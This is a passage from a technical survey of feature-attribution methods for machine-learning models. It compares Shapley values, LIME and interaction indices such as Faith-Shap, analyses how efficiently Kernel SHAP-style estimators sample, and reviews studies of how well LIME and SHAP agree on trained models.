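The Shapley value of "good" is $5 - 10/2 = 0$, that of "bad" is $-5 + 10/2 = 0$, and that of "not" is $-10/2 + 10/2 = 0$. All three words get zero, although they are the only words the model uses. Image LIME's wide kernel also gives zeros. Leave-one-out gives −5 to "good" and +5 to "bad", which correctly describes the effect of deleting them, but it gives zero to "not" because its reversals of "good" and "bad" cancel in the full text. Whenever the weights depend only on mask size, two interactions of the same order, equal in magnitude and opposite in sign, cancel for the feature they share.

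Interactions of different orders may cancel under one method but not another. For example, in $v = 8z_1z_2 - 12z_1z_3z_4$, feature 1 has a Shapley value of $8/2 - 12/3 = 0$. Fair-coin sampling gives it $8/2 - 12/4 = 1$, and leave-one-out gives it $8 - 12 = -4$. If one method gives a feature zero and another gives it a clearly nonzero coefficient, both with little sampling noise, the difference suggests that interactions are present.

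### Is $1/k$ the right share?

The argument for $1/k$ is that, for an all-or-nothing rule, it is the only division that satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and efficiency. LIME's shares satisfy symmetry and, in the image and table versions with wide kernels, the null player axiom, but they violate efficiency because they leave much of the output unassigned.

The value $1/2^{k-1}$ measures how often a member of the group decides the outcome when half of the other features are missing at random. Someone who wants to know the effect of deleting parts of an image may well prefer this measure. But it doesn't divide the prediction among the features, and readers who treat it as if it did will underrate every feature that works in a large group.

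A more serious objection applies to both numbers: a single number per feature hides the interactions, as Bordt and von Luxburg point out for Shapley values. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give an example in which equal division produces a poor summary. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each adds 1 unit of value, and each pair costs 0.2 units on average because some people don't cooperate:

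$$v(S) = |S| - 0.2\binom{|S|}{2} \quad \text{for } |S| \ge 2 .$$

With all eleven people the value is $11 - 0.2 \times 55 = 0$, so everyone's Shapley value is zero. Yet every team of two to ten people produces something. The axioms require this result, since there is nothing to divide, but a manager who saw only the zeros would learn nothing about how the team works. The manager needs one number for what a person contributes and another for how much a pair subtracts.

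The two positions don't conflict when a model has no interactions. One such model is the generalized additive model, which is a sum of curves, one per feature: $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \cdots + f_d(x_d)$. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if SHAP replaces removed features with values from background data, each feature's Shapley value in this model is its curve's value at the input minus the curve's average, even if the features are correlated. They trained such a model on US census data about commuting and ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings. The values for a place-of-work code lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

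A plot of many people's SHAP attributions reveals that features interact, which one person's attributions do not show. If age did not interact with other features, people of the same age would all get the same SHAP value for age, and plotting those values against age would give a curve. For a nearest-neighbour classifier of income with ten features, the points formed a scattered band instead. The band narrowed as Bordt and von Luxburg separated out interactions of higher and higher order, and it became a curve once they had separated out all orders.

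They also measured how much interaction four kinds of classifier contain, by averaging the orders of the output's pieces, weighted by size. The amount varied widely across four data sets. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high average order but tended to be less accurate than the additive model, so heavy interaction doesn't imply accuracy. It also doesn't imply complexity in any ordinary sense, since the rule "any one of ten features suffices" is easy to state but has an average order of 5 when written as all-or-nothing pieces.

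### Faith-Shap: a fit with product terms

Tsai and colleagues report interactions by extending the weighted fit. Their index, Faith-Shap, gives a coefficient $b_T$ to every set $T$ of up to $\ell$ features and minimises

$$\sum_{S} m_{|S|}\Bigl[v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le \ell} b_T\Bigr]^2$$

with the Shapley kernel as $m_{|S|}$, and with an exact match on the empty and full masks. For $\ell = 1$ this is the regression behind Kernel SHAP. For $\ell = 2$ the surrogate also has a term $b_{ij}z_iz_j$ for each pair.

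We can solve for the coefficients of the spam filter's phrase by hand. An irrelevant feature doesn't affect the other coefficients, so we can leave out word 1. By symmetry, the three phrase words share one coefficient $a$ and the three pairs share one coefficient $b$. Matching the filter's output exactly on the full phrase requires $3a + 3b = 24$, so $b = 8 - a$. The surrogate predicts $a$ for one word and $2a + b = a + 8$ for two, while the true output is 0 in both cases. With three features, the Shapley kernel weights one-word and two-word subsets equally, so the fit minimises $a^2 + (a+8)^2$, which gives $a = -4$ and $b = 12$.

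The complete explanation is 7 for word 1, −4 for each phrase word and 12 for each pair of phrase words, which adds up to 31. Its squared errors over the sixteen masks total 192, a tenth of the Shapley surrogate's 1,920. If any one of the three phrase words is enough, the coefficients are 20 for each of these words and −12 for each pair. Faith-Shap therefore distinguishes the two filters, which have identical Shapley values.

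In general, each set $S$ keeps its own interaction $m(S)$ and absorbs part of every larger one that the surrogate has no term for. If $S$ has $s$ members, Tsai and colleagues' formula for its coefficient is

$$b_S = m(S) + (-1)^{\ell-s}\,\frac{s}{\ell+s}\binom{\ell}{s} \sum_{T} \binom{t-1}{\ell}\binom{t+\ell-1}{\ell+s}^{-1} m(T),$$

where the sum runs over the sets $T$ that contain $S$ and have more than $\ell$ members, and $t$ is the size of $T$. For a three-way rule and $\ell = 2$, the formula gives 1/2 to a pair and −1/6 to a single feature, which are the 12 and −4 above.

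Tsai and colleagues prove that no other weighting in such a fit satisfies the interaction versions of Shapley's four axioms. This uniqueness depends on considering only weighted fits, because for $\ell > 1$ the axioms alone allow many indices.

A phrase word can have a negative coefficient even though no word in the phrase ever lowers the score. The −4 corrects for the pair terms, which on their own would predict 12 points when only two words of the phrase are present. Single and pair coefficients make sense only together, so a chart that shows them separately can mislead readers.

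### Competing interaction indices

The main alternative starts from the Shapley interaction index. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, give its form for a pair:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|A|!\,(d-|A|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(A \cup \{i,j\}) - v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A \cup \{j\}) + v(A)\bigr].$$

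The bracketed term is what the two features add together beyond what each adds alone. The index is positive when the features complement each other and negative when they are redundant. For two words in the phrase, the index is +12 if the filter requires the whole phrase and −12 if any one word is enough.

These indices and the Shapley values don't sum to the prediction, because the Shapley values already include every interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values remove this double counting. For pairs, they subtract half of each feature's pair indices from its Shapley value, so a phrase word gets $8 - \tfrac12(12 + 12) = -4$, the same as in Faith-Shap. The two methods give different values once a rule has four members. Faith-Shap then gives each pair 0.30 and each feature −0.20, while the n-Shapley values are 0.33 and −0.25.

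In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prefer the Shapley interaction index because a pair's index doesn't depend on the maximum order $\ell$ that the user chooses. Faith-Shap's coefficients can all change with $\ell$. For example, a word in the phrase gets 8 when $\ell$ is 1, −4 when it is 2 and 0 when it is 3. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that the pair indices solve their own weighted least-squares problem, so the indices can be estimated with a method like Kernel SHAP.

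The choice of interaction index can reverse a conclusion. In Tsai and colleagues' team example, with a penalty of 0.1 per pair, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the formula. The Shapley interaction index is exactly zero for every pair. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which suggests that people work better together. It assigns a person only what they achieve alone, which is nothing here, so it divides the whole output among the pairs. Tsai and colleagues chose the example to favour their index, but it shows that an instruction to report interactions separately also needs to specify which index to use.

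On real models, pair terms can make an explanation much clearer. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT language model's prediction for a film review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie". The words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative attribution, but their interaction was +0.818, the largest in the text. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a model's predicted price for a property in San Francisco. Shapley values credit latitude and longitude separately. With pair terms, latitude's own positive effect vanishes and the credit goes to the combination, which identifies the city.

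Adding interaction terms makes the explanation longer and harder to estimate. An image with 100 superpixels has 4,950 pairs, far more than the 1,000 masks in a default LIME run, so an ordinary regression couldn't determine all the coefficients. Higher-order interactions are even harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested them on checkerboard functions, which alternate between 0 and 1 and consist of a single interaction of known order. They estimated each masked output by averaging over 100 to a million background samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed lower-order effects that weren't in the function. Enough samples removed these effects for a three-way interaction, but for a seven-way interaction, Bordt and von Luxburg could reliably detect the interaction but not measure its size precisely.

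## 2020 to 2026: how many model calls a sampled fit needs to reach Shapley values

Kernel SHAP uses the right weights, so if it keeps every feature in the fit, its only error is sampling noise, which shrinks towards zero with more model calls. How fast it shrinks depends on how a program draws its masks and uses the outputs. On a German credit data set, Covert and Lee compared estimators of the same Shapley values and found that the slowest needed about 17,000 times as many samples as the fastest.

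### The usual estimator and the unbiased one

Suppose a program draws masks with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel, leaving out the empty and full ones. Every sampled mask then counts equally in the fit, and the coefficients depend on two averages:

$$b = M^{-1}(c - \kappa \mathbf{1}), \qquad M = E[zz^\top], \qquad c = E\bigl[z\,(v(z) - v(\emptyset))\bigr],$$

where $\kappa$ is whatever number makes the coefficients add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The usual Kernel SHAP estimates both $M$ and $c$ from the sampled masks. But $M$ only records how often features stay in together, which has nothing to do with the model, so Covert and Lee calculate it exactly and estimate only $c$. The result is linear in the sampled outputs, and its average over many runs is exactly the Shapley value at any sample size. They call it unbiased Kernel SHAP. For $n$ masks it simplifies to

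$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{v(N) - v(\emptyset)}{d} + \frac{2H}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(z_{ji} - \frac{|z_j|}{d}\Bigr)v(z_j), \qquad H = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{d-1},$$

where $z_{ji}$ is 1 if mask $j$ keeps feature $i$, and $|z_j|$ is the number of features it keeps.

In large samples, the error of the usual estimator has the same form, but with the residual $e$, the part of the output that the Shapley surrogate misses, in place of $v$:

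$$\hat\phi_i - \phi_i \approx \frac{2H}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(z_{ji} - \frac{|z_j|}{d}\Bigr)e(z_j).$$

If the model is additive, $e$ and the error are both zero, but the unbiased estimator is still noisy. Its noise also depends on the level of the outputs. Adding 100 points to every score of the spam filter $7z_1 + 24z_2z_3z_4$ changes neither the Shapley values nor the usual estimates, but makes the unbiased estimate for word 1 more than eight times as noisy.

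Covert and Lee measured bias and variance on 100 predictions from each of three data sets, with 256 samples per run and 100 runs per prediction. On census income data, the variance was 0.0208 for the unbiased estimator and 0.0007 for the usual one. The usual estimator's measured squared bias rounded to zero on all three data sets. The unbiased estimator's was 0.0002 on the census data, which is what 100 runs would show by chance. Covert and Lee recommend the usual estimator even though it has not been proven unbiased, and on this evidence they are clearly right.

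It isn't right for every model, though. The table gives the number of model calls that each estimator needs to bring the standard deviation of an attribution down to 0.5 points on the spam filter, according to the large-sample formulas. (Nobody would sample a filter with sixteen masks, but the arithmetic is easy to check.)

| Estimator | Word 1 | Each phrase word |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1,851 | 445 |
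| Usual | 880 | 1,662 |
| Unbiased, with paired masks | 925 | 342 |
| Usual, with paired masks | 176 | 332 |

Without pairing, the usual estimator needs nearly four times as many model calls for a phrase word, because the Shapley surrogate fits messages containing only part of the phrase so badly that the residuals are larger than the outputs. Real models tend to have a bigger additive part than this filter, which is presumably why the usual estimator did so well in the experiments.

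### Pairing each mask with its complement

The paired rows use a second proposal from Covert and Lee, which is to query each mask together with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the features the first one removes. In the error formula, $z_{ji} - |z_j|/d$ changes sign between a mask and its complement, so each pair contributes the difference $e(z) - e(1-z)$, and any part of the residual that is the same for both masks cancels.

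The residual is the sum of an even part, which has the same value on a mask and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign. Pairing each mask with its complement removes the variance from the even part. For the same number of model calls, it doubles the variance from the odd part, because the second call in each pair adds no new information about that part. Pairing therefore reduces the number of calls needed when the even part causes more than half of the variance. For the spam filter, the even part causes 90%, so the usual estimator needs only a fifth as many calls with pairing.

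Covert and Lee measured a larger reduction in samples from pairing. Without pairing, the usual estimator needed 12.7 times as many samples as with it on census data, 7.4 times on bank marketing data, 13.7 times on German credit data and 2.5 times on a breast cancer data set with 100 genes, or about nine times on average. Even with pairing, the unbiased estimator needed 40 to 422 times as many samples as the usual estimator with pairing.

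They prove that pairing helps the unbiased estimator when $v$ meets a certain condition. They also claim that it lowers the variance of each Shapley estimate for every $v$, which is wrong. Their argument shows that pairing lowers the variance of each entry of $c$, but a Shapley estimate combines several entries. For example, if a filter scores half a point when word 1 is present and minus half a point when it isn't, its score for the complement is always the negative of its score for the original sample. The second call adds no information, so pairing doubles the number of model calls needed for the same accuracy.

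### What pairing gets exactly right

If two features interact only as a pair, the Shapley surrogate's residual is zero when both are present or both are absent, and minus half the interaction when only one is present. This residual is the same for a mask and its complement, so pairing cancels it. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that if no interaction involves more than two features, paired Kernel SHAP returns the exact Shapley values once the sampled masks have full rank, meaning they determine all the coefficients. Without pairing, the same holds for additive models.

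A model with 100 features and only pairwise interactions thus needs 200 calls instead of $2^{100}$. These are the empty input, the full input, 99 inputs with a single feature each, and their complements. Each of those 99 features gets the average of how much the output rises when it is added to the empty input and how much the output falls when it is removed from the full input. The last feature gets the rest of the difference between the full and empty outputs. On the spam filter, which has a three-way interaction, this design gives 7, 12, 12 and 0 instead of the exact Shapley values 7, 8, 8 and 8.

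Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that the estimates are asymptotically normal. The estimates' covariance matrix has the same structure as the one for LIME's noise, but the estimates centre on the Shapley values. In a test with four features and 1,000 repetitions, the formula already matched the observed spread at 256 samples.

These main results hold up, but several statements around them need correcting:

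- They write that any $d-1$ linearly independent masks and their complements are enough for pairwise models. With four words, take the masks that keep word 1, word 2, and words 3 and 4 together. They are linearly independent, but they add up to the full mask, and no mask in the design separates word 3 from word 4. The masks also have to be independent of the full mask.
- They propose a test: if every such design gives the same answer, the model has no interactions above order two. A filter that adds 5 points whenever the number of words present is even passes this test, because with four words a mask and its complement always have the same parity. Yet it contains an interaction of order four. The failure does no damage to the attributions, which are correct (zero for every word).
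- Their proof that pairing is beneficial compares $n$ pairs with $n$ single masks, which is twice as many model calls. It doesn't establish a saving per call, and for a purely odd residual there is none.
- They answer the open question about the usual estimator's bias by saying that the sample sometimes fails to determine the coefficients, so that there is nothing to average. With two features that can't happen, and the estimator is unbiased.

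When the sample has full rank, only the odd part of the residual can bias the fit. Replacing every mask in a sample with its complement gives an equally likely sample in which the error from the even part has the opposite sign, so these errors average to zero. The fit is therefore unbiased for a model whose only interactions are pairwise.

An alternative to the regression is to sample orders of arrival, again pairing each order with its reverse, and average each feature's marginal contributions. Mayer and Wüthrich show that a single pair gives the exact value for any feature that has only pairwise interactions, provided none of them are with features that have higher-order interactions. Word 1 of the spam filter therefore gets exactly 7. Paired Kernel SHAP doesn't have this property, because noise from the phrase affects its estimate for word 1. But each pair of orders gives a phrase word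 either 0 or 12, and this method needs about 770 calls to reach a standard deviation of 0.5, against 332 for paired Kernel SHAP. Mayer and Wüthrich likewise found in a ten-feature example that Kernel SHAP did better once they counted model calls.

### Knowing when to stop

Covert and Lee determine the number of samples while the program runs. For the usual estimator, the program computes separate estimates from small batches of $m$ masks, measures their variance, and multiplies it by $m/n$ to get the variance at $n$ masks. It stops when the largest standard deviation falls below a fraction $t$, for example 0.01, of the gap between the largest and smallest attribution. Because variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, the program can also forecast how many masks it will need in total. In their tests, early forecasts were too high on average and improved with more samples.

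Measuring error against the gap is awkward when attributions are close together. On the spam filter the gap is 1 point, so with $t = 0.01$ the rule requires a standard deviation of 0.01 points, or about 830,000 calls with pairing. If all features had equal Shapley values, sampling would never stop. A user who knows how much error is tolerable can set that limit directly.

### Leverage scores: which masks to draw

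Sampling masks in proportion to the Shapley kernel is convenient but not optimal. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) instead samples them by leverage score, which measures how much each mask matters to the fit. A mask's leverage score is how much the surrogate's prediction for that mask would rise if the model's output for it rose by one point and the surrogate were refit to all masks.

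Shapley's formula lets us check this with four features. If the message with word 1 alone scores one point more, $\phi_1$ rises by 1/4, and so does the surrogate's prediction for that message. If the message with words 1 and 2 scores one point more, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ each rise by 1/12, and the prediction rises by 1/6. In general, a mask that keeps $t$ of $d$ features has the score

$$\ell = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{t}}.$$

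A mask's leverage score depends only on its size, because the Shapley kernel depends only on size and the features are interchangeable in the design. The scores of the $\binom{d}{t}$ masks of size $t$ sum to 1, so Leverage SHAP draws every size from 1 to $d-1$ equally often. Kernel SHAP draws the smallest and largest sizes more often than the middle ones. With 100 features, about 20% of its draws are masks that keep one feature or 99, and 0.4% are masks that keep 50, compared with 2% and 1% for Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP weights each sampled mask in proportion to $1/[t(d-t)]$ so that its estimates converge to the same values as Kernel SHAP's.

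Text LIME draws its masks in almost exactly this way. Refitting the stored outputs of a text LIME run with those weights and the efficiency constraint therefore gives Shapley values without another model call, provided the empty text is among the samples. With 5,000 masks of the four-word message, the refit changes word 1's attribution from LIME's 1.8 to 7 ± 0.23 and gives each phrase word 8 ± 0.33. This doesn't work for image LIME with 100 superpixels, because the small and large masks are missing.

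The guarantee concerns the weighted squared error of the surrogate over all masks,

$$L(b) = \sum_{0<|S|<d} \frac{1}{\binom{d-2}{|S|-1}}\Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} b_i\Bigr)^2 .$$

Musco and Witter prove that with a number of calls of order

$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\epsilon\delta},$$

the estimate satisfies $L(\hat\phi) \le (1+\epsilon)\,L(\phi)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. We can turn this into a bound on the attributions. Moving the coefficients away from the Shapley values without changing their total raises $L$ by exactly $d-1$ times the squared distance, so

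$$\sum_i (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2 \le \frac{\epsilon\, L(\phi)}{d-1}.$$

For the spam filter, $L(\phi) = 1{,}440$ and the bound is $480\epsilon$. For an additive model, both are zero. Strong interactions worsen the linear fit and make $L(\phi)$ large, so the same $\epsilon$ allows larger errors.

Kernel SHAP had no finite-sample guarantee until *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proved bounds that cover it. *Provably Adaptive Linear Approximation for the Shapley Value and Beyond* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) tightened the known bounds for existing unbiased estimators.

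### Modelling the interactions to remove their noise

The noise comes from what the surrogate misses, so adding interaction terms should reduce it. The k-additive method of Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, from the same paper as the interaction index for pairs, fits all interactions up to order $k$. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses a simpler parametrisation and allows any chosen set of interactions. It fits a surrogate with product terms such as $b_{23}z_2z_3$ under the Shapley kernel, then divides each term's coefficient equally among the features in it.

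With all pairs included and all masks in the fit, the surrogate is the second-order Faith-Shap explanation. For the spam filter, its coefficients are −4 for each phrase word and 12 for each pair of them. Each word belongs to two pairs and gets half of each pair's coefficient, so its total is $-4 + 6 + 6 = 8$, its Shapley value. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the Shapley values for any model and any set of product terms, even if the surrogate omits interactions that the model has. They also prove that the k-additive method converges to the Shapley values for every $k$, which earlier work had shown for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$.

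When the masks are paired, PolySHAP with all pair terms returns exactly the same estimates as plain Kernel SHAP, provided there are enough masks to fit both. Kernel SHAP needs far fewer masks because it has only $d$ coefficients to determine. *PolySHAP* conjectured that going from any higher odd order to the next even order also leaves the estimates unchanged, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves it.

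The reason is that Shapley values depend only on the odd part of $v$ itself,

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}.$$

This is because every Shapley value changes sign if we score each message by the words it lacks instead of those it has. A word that raised the score when added now lowers it by the same amount when the words are added in reverse order. The even part of $v$ is the same under both scorings, so its Shapley values equal their own negatives and must be zero.

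Order-three terms help, but there are many. A full third-order surrogate has 1,350 coefficients with 20 features and 166,750 with 100. OddSHAP, the estimator in *An Odd Estimator*, therefore selects a few. It draws paired masks, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs, and uses the trees to find the strongest interactions of odd order. It writes each interaction as a product of +1s and −1s, so an interaction of odd order is an odd function. It then runs the constrained regression with only those interactions and the single-feature terms, allowing one coefficient for every ten model calls. With fewer than ten calls per feature, it returns the Shapley values of the tree ensemble, which may not converge to the model's.

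Witter, Liu and Musco's *Estimating Shapley Values for Explainable AI via Richer Model Approximations* describes regression-adjusted Monte Carlo, which can use any surrogate $h$ whose Shapley values are easy to compute. In their RegressionMSR, $h$ is a tree ensemble. The method computes $h$'s Shapley values exactly and adds an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values of the remainder $v - h$. Because Shapley values are linear, the sum is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values of $v$. A poor surrogate makes the estimate less accurate but doesn't change what it converges to.

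*An Odd Estimator* compares these methods on 30 predictions per model, all with paired masks and roughly 100 calls per feature. The entries are mean squared errors, comparable within a row but not between rows because the models' outputs have different scales.

| Model (features) | Calls | Unbiased | Leverage SHAP | PolySHAP, order 3 | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews (14) | 1,440 | 0.00075 | 0.000077 | 0.000080 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
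| Trees, house prices (15) | 1,722 | 0.028 | 0.00034 | 0.00000032 | 0.000013 | 0.00000051 |
| Vision transformer (16) | 1,705 | 0.00012 | 0.000035 | 0.000038 | 0.000010 | 0.000013 |
| Trees, tumours (30) | 2,281 | 0.022 | 0.000032 | 0.000040 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| Trees, health survey (79) | 5,864 | 0.047 | 0.00062 | – | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Trees, crime rates (101) | 11,126 | 36 | 0.75 | – | 0.56 | 0.13 |

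Third-order terms cut the error about a thousandfold on the house-price trees but don't reduce it on the two neural networks. One reason is that the networks have substantial interactions of order five and above, as the benchmark's spectral measurements confirm. Another method in the comparison assumes that such interactions are zero, and it did very well on the tumour trees and badly on both networks. The tree-based surrogates also have an advantage on tabular data, where the models they approximate are trees too. The choice of method hardly matters in practice for the film reviews, where the typical error is about 0.009 with Leverage SHAP and 0.007 with OddSHAP.

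OddSHAP's running time grows with the cube of the number of model calls, so the regression takes up a significant share of that time when the model is fast to query.

### Budgets for 20 and 100 features

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that all these estimators share one error formula. To first order, each behaves like a regression-adjusted estimator with some surrogate $h$, and its mean squared error is a variance that depends on $v - h$ and the sampling rule, divided by the number of calls. Unbiased Kernel SHAP has $h = 0$. The usual version has the best linear surrogate under the Shapley kernel, whether or not that surrogate reduces noise, which explains why it did poorly on the phrase words. Liu and colleagues propose taking a pilot sample, then choosing $h$ and the sampling rule to minimise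 the variance directly.

The large-sample error formula is useful only if it holds at a practical number of model calls. If outputs are bounded and the total variance grows in proportion to $d$, a number of calls of order $d\log^4 d$ is provably enough for the formula to hold for Kernel SHAP, and $d\log^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP. The constants are unspecified, so the first two rows of the table set them to 1 and use natural logarithms. Only the growth from left to right in those rows is meaningful. The last row applies the error formula, without pairing, to a model whose residuals are equally large on masks of every size. It gives the number of calls needed to reduce each attribution's standard deviation to a tenth of the typical residual.

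| | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| $d\log^4 d$ (Kernel SHAP) | 1,611 | 44,976 |
| $d\log^2 d$ (Leverage SHAP) | 179 | 2,121 |
| Calls according to the error formula | 674 | 1,025 |

Going from 20 features to 100 multiplies the sufficient budget by 28 for Kernel SHAP and by 12 for Leverage SHAP, but the number of calls the formula gives rises by only about half. The proof does not establish whether the formula is already accurate at 1,025 calls with 100 features. Still, a few hundred to a few thousand calls is a realistic budget in both cases if the residuals are moderate. With 100 features, however, the attributions are usually smaller, and separating two features that are adjacent in the ranking can take many more calls.

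Image LIME with a flat kernel would need 400 calls for the same precision, whatever the number of features. It needs fewer calls because it weights all masks equally, but its estimates converge to the Banzhaf values instead of the Shapley values.

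## 2022 to 2026: how far LIME and Shapley attributions agree on trained models

Most published comparisons of LIME with Shapley values change several settings at once, so we can't tell whether a low agreement score comes from the weights, the replacement rule, the bandwidth, the ridge penalty or too few samples. Few comparisons use exact Shapley values, even on data sets small enough to allow it.

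### The disagreement study

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare attribution values across methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these comparisons. The last column shows their results for LIME and Kernel SHAP on photographs.

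| Measure | Definition | LIME and Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top features that both lists contain | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | share that both lists have in the same position | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders | 0.90 |
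| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.93 |

The model was ResNet-18, an image classifier, and each of the 1,449 photographs got 100 masks. The agreement is high partly because of the choice of features. Krishna and colleagues used segmentation maps that outline whole objects and the background as superpixels, so a typical photograph has only a few segments. With two segments, every size-based weighting gives the same difference between their attributions, and with three, every symmetric weighting gives the same differences. Having few segments also keeps sampling noise small, since an image with five has only 32 possible masks. Images divided into LIME's usual hundred or so superpixels would be a harder test.

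The study also explained a recurrent network that sorts news sentences by topic, using 500 masks per sentence. LIME's rank correlation with the other five methods averaged 0.273, and Kernel SHAP's averaged 0.113. Four of the six methods use gradients, so these averages don't directly measure how well LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed with each other. They probably agreed much less on text than on images. If their correlation had been 0.9, as it was on images, Kernel SHAP's correlation with the gradient methods would have had to average −0.08. Sentences averaged about 44 words, and at that length 500 masks leave each Kernel SHAP value with noise of about 13% of the typical residual. LIME and Kernel SHAP also weight the masks differently, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the noise.

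COMPAS, one of the datasets Krishna and colleagues used, has seven features and therefore only 128 masks. With 2,000 samples, Kernel SHAP should have been practically exact on it. The six methods' explanations agreed no better, and often worse, for a neural network than for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with a model's complexity, although interaction between features is the only kind of complexity that matters for the effect of the weights.

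Sarpong and Commey summarise the study with a median rank correlation below 0.5. That figure pools all six methods, but the image result for LIME and Kernel SHAP is far higher.

### Two studies of tables from 2026

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and leave-one-out on 32 data sets, using logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 200 samples. LIME added Gaussian noise to the feature values and used a kernel width of 0.1, while Kernel SHAP replaced features with a baseline. The two methods therefore differed in value function, weights and bandwidth, and we can't tell from their scores which of these differences affected the results.

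The narrow kernel could by itself have left LIME with almost no data. Suppose the noise on each normalised feature also had a standard deviation of 0.1. The effective sample size would then be about

$$200 \times 0.75^{\,d/2},$$

which is 11 for 20 features, when the surrogate has 21 coefficients to estimate. The data sets averaged 92 features, and stronger noise would make matters worse. With so little weight in the fit, the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero.

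The results are consistent with this. One score measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well attributions track the change in the prediction when features are perturbed. On inputs that all the models classified correctly, average scores across the accuracy bands ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME, 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP, and 0.81 to 0.94 for leave-one-out. LIME's attributions also changed least under small changes to the input, with an average of 0.18 in one band against 1.36 for Kernel SHAP. This may be because LIME's coefficients were close to zero, rather than because the method is more robust.

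Pereira and colleagues point out that leave-one-out does well on the first score because the method and the score perturb features in similar ways. The spam filter shows how much this can matter. Its leave-one-out values are 7, 24, 24 and 24. Its Shapley values (7, 8, 8 and 8) have a correlation of +1 with them, and its Banzhaf values (7, 6, 6 and 6) have a correlation of −1. A score that removes one feature at a time would therefore rate the Shapley values as high as possible and the Banzhaf values as low as possible, even though the two sets never differ by more than 2 points.

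Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used larger samples and checked how much the attributions varied between runs. The model was a random forest that predicts from 12 features whether a person in the US census data earns over $50,000. For 120 people, Patel ran Kernel SHAP with 1,500 masks and 40 background rows, and LIME with 5,000 perturbed rows and its binning switched off. The median rank correlation between two runs on the same person was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

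Patel doesn't report the correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP, but the repeat runs give a yardstick for anyone who measures it. If both methods had the same limits, noise alone would hold their correlation to roughly

$$\sqrt{0.997 \times 0.944} \approx 0.97.$$

(This is the usual correction for measurement error and is only approximate for ranks.) A correlation of 0.96 would therefore be weak evidence of a systematic difference, while 0.8 would be strong evidence.

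LIME and Kernel SHAP are likely to differ systematically in this set-up, because LIME without bins assigns each numerical column a slope instead of a share of the prediction. In the main experiment, Patel rounded each person's age to the midpoint of one of three equal-width bins before the forest received it. This changed the predicted class for only 5.8% of people. Age's share of the total attribution moved by a median of 5.2 percentage points under Kernel SHAP and 1.2 under LIME.

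Patel suggests that part of this is due to efficiency, the requirement that Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. A shift in the output must therefore appear in some attribution, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. Consistent with this, the change in age's Shapley value had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with the change in the prediction, depending on the binning, while the correlation for LIME was never above 0.24. LIME also smooths out the steps that rounding creates, because it fits a straight line across them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

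### Images with the same grey patches

For images, *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* comes closest to isolating the effect of the weights. It divides each image into 64 square patches, turns removed patches grey for both methods, and allows each method 800 model calls. The classifiers are versions of EfficientNet-B2 trained on four data sets.

Its LIME draws the number of removed patches from an exponential distribution with mean $\sigma$ and rounds down. That removes 1.5 patches on average at $\sigma = 2$ and 7.5 at $\sigma = 8$, so even the widest setting leaves most of the image intact. If the fit weights all sampled images equally, a patch in a pairwise interaction gets about 95% of the interaction's effect at $\sigma = 2$ and 80% at $\sigma = 8$, after subtracting the attribution of an irrelevant patch, compared with 50% under Shapley values.

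The SHAP version is only approximately Shapley. It removes $x$ patches with probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(x+1)(65-x)},$$

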